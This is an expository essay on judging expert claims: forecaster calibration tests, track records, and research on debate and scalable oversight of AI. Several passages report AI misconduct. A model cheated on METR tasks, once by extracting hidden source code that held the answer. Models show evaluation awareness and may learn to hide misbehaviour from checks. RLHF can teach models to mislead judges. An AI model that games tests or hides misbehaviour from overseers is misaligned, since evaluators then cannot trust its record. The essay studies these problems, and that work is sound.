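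The Brier score, which squares each forecast's error, does distinguish them. The first forecaster averages 0.25 and the second scores a perfect 0. But if the weather depended on a fair coin toss, someone who knew this would say 50% every day and also average 0.25. A judge cannot tell from that score whether the forecaster has missed a pattern or knows that there isn't one.

The judge could instead check odd days and even days separately. The forecaster who always says 50% would then fail, because it rains on every day in one group and on none in the other. This suggests that enough checks like this might expose anyone who was bluffing.

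### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can, given enough time, come as close to perfect calibration as he likes on any sequence of wet and dry days.

The forecaster has to choose his forecasts partly at random. If he followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

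The following method is close to one that Foster published in 1999. The forecaster uses only round figures, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. For each figure, he keeps a tally of how many more wet days there have been after forecasting it than the figure implied. If any tally is exactly zero, he uses that figure. Otherwise, because the tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive, there must be two neighbouring figures where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. He picks one of these two at random.

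Suppose it rained on 10 of the 20 days when a forecaster gave a 40% chance of rain, two more than expected, and on 8 of the 20 days when he gave a 50% chance, two fewer than expected. He then tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 40% and 50%.

| Weather | If the coin chose 40% | If the coin chose 50% | Average change in the total miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | worse by 0.6 | better by 0.5 | worse by 0.05 |
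| Dry | better by 0.4 | worse by 0.5 | worse by 0.05 |

The average change is small and is the same whatever the weather does. The forecaster can make it smaller by using figures that are closer together, and the luck of the tosses evens out over many days. Even an opponent who knows the method and every past forecast cannot stop him, as long as the opponent has to settle each day's weather before the coin lands. Later work extended the result to forecasters who must be calibrated on many selections of days at once, such as odd days and even days.

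### Why a cleverer test does not help

Alvaro Sandroni generalised this in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003). He considered any test that runs for a number of days fixed in advance, then passes or fails a forecaster based on the forecasts and the weather. To be fair to real experts, the test should give anyone who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni showed that if it does, someone who knows nothing can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

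The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who controls the weather and wants him to fail.

1. Suppose the opponent has to move first, by announcing the probabilities she will use to choose the weather. The forecaster now knows the true probabilities. He uses them as his forecasts and passes with a chance of at least 95%, because the judge designed the test that way.
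2. Over a fixed number of days there are only finitely many sequences of weather, and so only finitely many patterns of passes and failures that a plan for forecasting can produce. The game is therefore finite.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. It states that if both players may randomise, neither is worse off for having to reveal their strategy first.
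4. So the forecaster can also move first. There is some random way of choosing a plan that gives him at least a 95% chance of passing against every possible sequence of weather.

A race between three horses illustrates this. The judge asks a tipster to name two horses and passes him if one of them wins. A tipster who knows the true chances names the two most likely winners and has at least a two-thirds chance of passing. A tipster who knows nothing can name two at random and have a two-thirds chance of passing, whichever horse wins.

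If one horse is a strong favourite, the knowledgeable tipster will pass more often than that. But the judge can use this to set a stricter test only if it already knows the race has a favourite.

### Assumptions that make testing possible

Sandroni's judge has to be fair to experts in every possible world, including one where the weather is a coin toss and an honest expert can only say 50%. A judge who can rule out such worlds can be stricter. The test of 300 answers rules them out by assuming that every question has an answer a real expert would know. Someone who guesses then has almost no chance of passing, but an honest expert who says that a question can't be answered will also fail.

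Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni and two colleagues found a less drastic restriction in 2010. The expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. An expert with the right theory can do this, but a bluffer cannot reliably avoid detection. The judge must assume the world is regular enough for someone to learn its frequencies in this way.

The judge can also compare two forecasters. For each one, the judge multiplies together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Suppose it rains on nine days out of ten, and one forecaster says 90% every day while the other says 50%. The first gave the actual sequence a probability of about 3.9% and the second about 0.1%, which favours the first by about 40 to 1. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, a rival who doesn't has at most a 5% chance of ever getting 20 times ahead.

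In 2008 Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein built a test that compares two forecasters and picks out the informed one, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. They had to assume that one of the two is informed. If neither is, the judge learns only which forecaster did better.

The last way to stop bluffing is to limit how much the forecaster can calculate. Sandroni proved that a bluffing strategy exists, but finding it may be extremely hard. In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a test that a judge can run quickly. They showed that in some worlds a bluffer could pass it only by solving problems thought to be beyond any practical computer.

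Suppose, for example, one stretch of outcomes encodes a large number and the next encodes its two prime factors. Someone who knows where the outcomes come from can predict the factors, and the judge can check them by multiplying. A bluffer would have to factor the number to make the same prediction. The judge must therefore assume that the claimant cannot factor it, and that assumption is least safe when the claimant is much more capable than the judge.

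### When everybody follows the best performers

People who use track records usually belong to a community whose members also learn from one another, and this can cause trouble even if every record is accurate. Huang, in *Track Records*, built a computer model of scientists trying to find out how often a biased coin lands on heads. They consider six possible answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. In each round, every scientist does the following:

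1. She tosses the coin once and updates her opinion, with some random error. Some scientists are consistently more error-prone than others.
2. She looks at how well everyone has predicted past tosses, and chooses the best performers as her informants. The most demanding scientists listen only to the top 5%, and the most open-minded to the top half.
3. She combines her own opinion with the average opinion of her informants. Some scientists rely almost entirely on themselves and others almost entirely on their informants.

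Huang compared this with a version in which the scientists rank each other but form their opinions alone. Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate overall than those who listened to nobody. Their standing in the community was also much more weakly linked to their accuracy.

Huang's explanation is that some scientists do well in the early rounds by luck. Everyone can see their records and moves towards their opinions, so the mistakes spread. More evidence does not fully correct these mistakes, because once the scientists nearly agree, their records hardly differ. If the coin lands on heads 70% of the time, someone who says 72% will have an average Brier score only 0.0004 worse than someone who says 70%. That gap would take about 8,400 tosses to reach twice its typical random variation, but Huang's runs lasted 100 rounds.

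She tried two remedies. When the scientists listened to nobody until the 51st round, accuracy improved greatly. When half of them chose their informants at random, it improved less, because they sometimes listened to people who were bad at the task. Neither remedy is easy to apply. Experiments may be too expensive to repeat 50 times before anybody acts on the results, and no individual scientist has a good reason to volunteer to listen to poor performers.

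Other models give more encouraging results. In one by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, which Huang discusses, the least reliable members of a community learn to consult the most reliable ones, but they learn slowly, and each sees only the results of the people they consulted. Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulated agents also found their best members, in a model where informants did not change their answers in response to anyone else's. A judge should therefore give more weight to a record if the expert made the predictions before hearing what the leading figures thought. Huang's model does not show how often real sciences go wrong in this way, although she suggests that early, widely admired findings in psychology that nobody could later reproduce may be a partial example.

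### A record that depends on the scoring

In Huang's model it is always clear whether a prediction came true, but the results of AI tests can be much less clear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. METR gives each system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures.

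In June 2026, METR (2026) published the results of such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

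| How METR treated the attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the smallest estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The largest would put it far ahead of both.

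The right choice depends on what the judge wants to know. Someone who wants to hand the model a task and get a result without cheating should count cheating as failure. This may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had tried. Counting cheating as success makes sense only for someone who doesn't care how the model gets its results, and even then the score partly measures how easy METR's tests are to break. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR can correct only for the cheating it detects.

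METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR had still not added the model to its public list of time horizons by mid-August. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's newer tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The earlier tests were unreliable above 16 hours, so METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer.

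Fithian (2026) questioned the scale itself in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times that METR uses. A systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. A judge can therefore be more confident that AI systems are improving quickly than that a particular system has a horizon of 11 hours.

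### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Even an accurate and well-scored record covers only claims that somebody could check. The Greek historian Herodotus describes how King Croesus of Lydia overlooked this. To decide which oracle to trust, Croesus sent messengers to seven of them to ask, on the hundredth day, what he was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot, which he thought nobody could guess. The oracle at Delphi got it right. Croesus then asked whether he should attack Persia, and the oracle replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire.

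The test was well designed for what it measured, because Croesus chose the question himself and kept the answer secret. But knowing what a distant king is cooking is different from knowing who will win a war, and neither kind of knowledge shows that the oracle wants the king to win. The oracle's reply about the war was also so vague that it would have counted as correct whichever side lost.

A track record on checkable claims supports a claimant's uncheckable ones if the claimant uses the same method for both, has the same incentives to get both right and report them honestly, and cannot tell which claims can be checked.

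Astronomers have an excellent record of predicting eclipses. The same equations can show that an eclipse happened on a certain day 10,000 years ago, and we have good reason to believe that result even though nobody recorded the eclipse. Astronomers would be less sure where on Earth it was visible, because the planet's rotation has slowed unevenly. They know about this limit because they understand the method. A judge who sees only the list of successful predictions would not know where the limit is.

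Judges have particular reason to be cautious about an AI system's track record. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete its research tasks without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. All of this work can be checked, yet someone who had checked only the monitoring would have badly overestimated the agents' success at the other tasks.

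The gap may be wider where checking is difficult. Developers train AI systems by rewarding successful answers, which is easiest when a computer can recognise success, as in coding and mathematics. Training therefore most directly improves the abilities that a track record later measures. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review, some of METR's November tests called for judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

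Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI systems can do in real work. OpenAI's figures partly support him. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol implies a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person about 11 hours. The figures are not directly comparable, because they concern different tasks and possibly different models. METR also times people who are new to a project, and they need longer than OpenAI's own staff would. But METR has also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

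A good record on checkable claims may not carry over to uncheckable ones if the claimant's incentives differ. A confidence trickster may repay several small loans on time so that the victim will agree to a large one. His record is perfect because repaying the small loans was profitable, but repaying the large one is not. Similarly, a claimant may be careful with checkable claims because mistakes would be embarrassing, but careless or dishonest where nobody will ever find out.

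Suppose a judge thinks a claimant is equally likely to be honest about everything or honest only about claims people can check. Both kinds of claimant would get 300 out of 300 checkable claims right, so the likelihood ratio is one and the judge should still think each is 50% likely. Checking more claims, even 3,000, wouldn't change this.

A judge can protect against claimants that lie only when they believe nobody is checking by hiding which claims will be checked. This works less well if the claimant can recognise the checks. Suppose a claimant lies about 10% of the time when it believes nobody is checking. If it cannot recognise checks at all, its chance of getting through 300 of them without a lie is practically zero. If it recognises 95% of them, it will lie in only about 0.5% of checks and has a 22% chance of a clean record. A judge who saw that record would put its error rate below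 1%, even though it lies in about 10% of the claims it believes are unchecked.

Some AI systems recognise tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", its predecessor. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch, but warned that it might worry more if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A clean record would then be weak evidence of good behaviour, since a model that hides its misbehaviour would also have one.

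Hiding the checks works only if the claimant can't tell checkable claims from uncheckable ones. A prophet who predicts the weather and also describes the afterlife knows which claims his listeners can verify. The judge can sometimes get around this by asking questions whose answers the claimant wrongly believes nobody can check. For example, a historian who has found an unpublished diary could ask a medium what its author did on a certain day. The historian would learn whether the medium invents answers when it seems safe, but not whether the medium knows anything about the afterlife.

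A longer track record can therefore raise a judge's confidence only so far when the judge doubts that the record carries over to claims nobody can check. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that a claimant's record carries over to an uncheckable yes-or-no question, and would treat the answer as a coin toss if it didn't. If the record shows that the claimant is right 99% of the time, the judge should be about 84% confident in the answer. Improving the record to 99.9%, which takes roughly ten times as many checks, would raise that confidence only to about 85%. Becoming certain that the original 99% record carries over would raise it to 99%.

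## Experiments with weak judges and stronger AI systems

A judge who knows how often a claimant has been right may still be unsure about a particular answer. Computer scientists have run experiments on ways to help judges assess individual answers. They ask a judge a question that the judge cannot answer well alone, let better-informed people or AI systems argue about it, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. The experimenters have an answer key, so they can see every false claim that the judge accepts, which nobody could do for Locke's brick-maker.

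### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems stronger than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner, which earns a reward. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, systems trained this way should learn to tell the truth because doing so wins debates. In theory, perfect debaters could settle every question in PSPACE for a judge with little computing power, the same class that interactive proofs cover. But Irving and his colleagues had tested debate only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and did not know whether it would work with human judges.

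Later researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. A coin toss decides which of two answers the adviser defends, so the adviser defends the false one half the time. The recommendation itself therefore gives the judge no information about which answer is true, and the judge can learn only from the reasons and evidence that come with it.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much either method helps, because some judges start out knowing more than others. A better measure is the share of the gap between judge and expert that the method closes:

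share closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (expert's accuracy − accuracy alone).

For example, if a judge scores 60% alone and 80% with help, and an expert scores 90%, the help has closed two thirds of the gap.

### Judges who could not read the story

The early results were mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions in one or two turns, but the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided.

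*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate. The researchers recruited 19 people, most of them students on New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended rival answers to a question about it. The judge saw only short quotations from the story, which the software verified. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

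When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time, while a dishonest GPT-4 deceived them 13% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI debaters more skilful. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers' software kept the most persuasive. The questions were of the same kind. The judges, 21 trained people and several AI models, had not seen the story.

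| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Expert | Gap closed by consultancy | Gap closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% | 56% | 80% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% | 71% | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% | at most 62% | at most 97% |
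| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |

The 97% is probably too high, because the 89% comes from an earlier test of people who had read the stories, on a set that included more doubtful questions. If experts would score 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap. The human judges still did well, and they had some idea of when they were right. After debates without questions from the judge, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

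The quotations seem to have mattered more than the arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that in one of Khan's tests, quotations alone helped more than quotations and arguments together. Khan and his co-authors also admit that without certified quotations, a debater could have invented a story in which the false answer was true. The debaters had searched a long text and brought back a few sentences that the judges could understand and trust. So the judges were not relying only on who argued better, which Goldman called indirect argumentative justification.

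### Judges who could see everything

Much of the gain might then come from giving the judge data it lacked, and lacking data is the mildest form of not understanding a claim. Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions, with AI models as both debaters and judges. In three of the sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge had the same information as the debaters and usually differed only in being a weaker model.

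Debate beat consultancy overall, both on tasks with a hidden text and on tasks without one. But on tasks without a hidden text, debate gave weak judges little or no advantage over answering alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve significantly, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. On tasks with a hidden text, even the weak judges did best when they read the text themselves. Kenton and his co-authors consider consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because its advisers are wrong half the time.

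They also examined 12 logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument, but this helps only if the judge can recognise that it is a flaw.

Real advisers choose what to recommend, so the closest comparison is with cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen. In those cases, Kenton and his co-authors found that the consultant was right on 84% of the questions without a hidden text. The judges found it as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, they were much better at rejecting the stronger model's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

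The trade-off is easier to see with invented figures. Suppose an adviser is right on 84 questions out of 100.

| | Judge accepts, when the adviser is right | Judge accepts, when the adviser is wrong | Accepted answers that are right | Judge's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After consultancy | 90% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| After a debate | 80% | 50% | 89% | 75% |

The judge is slightly less accurate after the debate, but the answers it accepts are more reliable, which is better for anyone who would rather have no answer than act on a false one. In this example, the judge learned nothing from consultancy, since 84% of the adviser's answers were right to begin with.

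In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of models and scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

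Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking. For example, Elasky and colleagues reviewed the correct verdicts of one of these judges. Without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With one, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and had started summarising what the two sides said instead.

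Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we cannot tell whether either would be enough alone, and five pairs are too few to support a general rule. The successful pairs also had the most capable models. But the result is consistent with the logic puzzle results, because an objection helps only a judge who can follow it up. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

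### Judges who start out wrong

Laypeople usually have opinions about the subjects on which they consult experts, unlike the judges in Michael's debates, who had no opinion about the stories beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, though debate helped the mainstream group more. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and 9.9% after a debate.

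*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, compared with about 50% after consultancy.

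The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and that 38 of them were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. The gain is statistically significant, but 53 is not clearly better than the 46 expected from random guessing. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but the judges were still unreliable. Assuming an expert would get every question right, debate closed about 28% of the gap between the judges' initial accuracy and the expert's. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

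Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%.

Larger panels of AI judges did not significantly help either, and discussion among copies of the same model could do harm. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of varied models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. People have shared weaknesses too, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges of debates remain open to cognitive biases.

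### When the gap grows

All these experiments used systems that people could still test. It is harder to know what will happen as the claimants get further ahead of the judge.

Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the true answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent did. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, since no opponent answered them when they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was small.

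In these tests the debaters improved while the judge stayed the same. If the arguments become too hard for the judge to follow, making both debaters more skilled may stop helping. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The suggested explanation is that weak judges find it easier to check a consensus than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, while strong judges can learn from the conflict. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, and a consensus protects the judge only if the advisers do not share a mistake or a reason to mislead.

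In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system affects oversight. They rated models on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, and fitted curves to the results of four games between an overseer and a stronger system. They then considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then helps to check a still stronger one. For a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger player should win about 91% of ordinary contests, they estimated the following chances of successful oversight.

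| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding hidden impostors | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate weakness in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, but it would still fail almost half the time, and more often with stronger systems. These figures come from a model fitted to games, so they are better evidence about the direction of the trend than about how often people would fail to control a particular system.

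### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on one side being able to point out the other's mistakes. That may be impossible even when the two sides are equally capable, because a false argument can have many steps and only one error, which neither side may be able to find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the 250-digit number Boudot and his colleagues factored is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these million statements is false, but her opponent would have to factor the number to find it. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so the opponent may know that her conclusion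 is wrong but not which statement is false. If the judge has time to examine only one range, the opponent has to guess which, and will almost always lose.

An interactive proof avoids this through its random questions, but an ordinary argument lacks the structure that makes those questions work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore changed the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true. The prover may then dispute one of the probabilities, and the next round is about that smaller claim.

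Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong, because she knows no more than he does about any particular step. If the conclusion needs all 100 steps and the judge treats them as independent, the chance that they all hold is only about 37%, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw.

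But an estimator could treat an honest argument the same way. If all 100 steps are true and he gives each a 99% probability, every estimate is almost right, so the prover gains little by disputing any one of them. Yet multiplied together, the estimates give her whole argument only about a 37% chance of being correct.

The protocol therefore has to assume that every true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its steps are slightly off. For example, an argument from ten independent considerations, any six of which would be enough, is stable. Even if the estimator gives each only a 90% probability, the conclusion is still 99.8% likely. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one.

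A long argument in which every step is essential is not stable. This excludes many mathematical proofs in their usual form, but a judge can send those to a proof checker. A historian's case for the date of a document is more likely to be stable, because it may rest on the handwriting, the paper and several independent references. It is an open question how many important claims have stable arguments, and a judge who cannot follow a claim may also be unable to tell whether the argument for it is stable.

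### Being convinced and being right

An argument can make a judge more confident without making the judge more accurate, so the persuasiveness of AI systems doesn't show that people can learn the truth from them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

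The AI system's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length. A judge checking a persuader's claims would be at the same disadvantage, because checking also takes time. Hearing ten claims in a minute may be more convincing than hearing one, but it leaves the judge less time to examine each.

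*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares how well AI systems persuade people of true and false answers. People with little confidence in their own answer were as likely to be persuaded of a false answer as a true one. False arguments were relatively unpersuasive only to people who were already confident in the correct answer. Confidence was poor protection, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

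For an undecided listener, then, being persuaded in these conversations was no evidence that the claim was true. If a system argues for true and false claims equally often and persuades 70% of listeners either way, half of the people it persuades will end up with a false belief. If it persuaded only 50% when arguing for false claims, about 58% of the persuaded listeners would be right. Arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped AI systems, so this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

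*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training an AI system on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. Researchers hope that debate will make convincing falsehoods less likely to win approval, because an opponent can expose them. Until recently, most experiments had only asked existing models to debate, without training them on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) reports the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. It compared debate training with ordinary training in which another AI system awards the scores. The paper also cites work in which training improved accuracy in mathematics but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

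### Questions without an answer key

Experimenters can score a judge only on questions whose answers are already known, which limits the questions they can use. Michael and Khan both used reading questions on which every careful reader had agreed. On disputed or ambiguous questions, the debaters might have nothing decisive to quote.

Their judges also had help from known answers. Michael and colleagues told everyone the right answer after each debate, so a judge who had fallen for a trick could watch for it next time. A judge could not get this feedback on claims that nobody can check. Khan's judges received no feedback after their initial training and still reached 88% accuracy, which suggests that they did not need constant correction. However, they had already practised on questions with known answers.

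The liars may also have been unusually weak. Developers had trained most of the AI debaters to be honest and helpful, and GPT-4's failures as a dishonest consultant show how much this can inflate the judge's accuracy. Human debaters may also have missed dishonest strategies that a more capable system would find. Success against these opponents doesn't show that the judge would succeed against the best possible one, whereas the soundness error of an interactive proof limits the chance that any prover, however capable, could convince the verifier of a false claim.

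Applying the results to unanswerable questions means extrapolating, as does applying a track record to claims that nobody can check. The judge needs reason to think that whatever made debate work in the experiments is still present. If debate worked because debaters could produce certified quotations, it should work better for a dispute about what a treaty says than for one about the unity of Christ with the Father. In the dispute about Christ, the debaters could quote scripture accurately but still be unable to show the judge which reading was true.

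Researchers could narrow the gap by holding debates on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether an unfinished drug trial will succeed, and scoring the judges when the results arrive. During the debate, there would be no answer key for anyone to consult or leak. This method would still cover only questions that somebody eventually answers.
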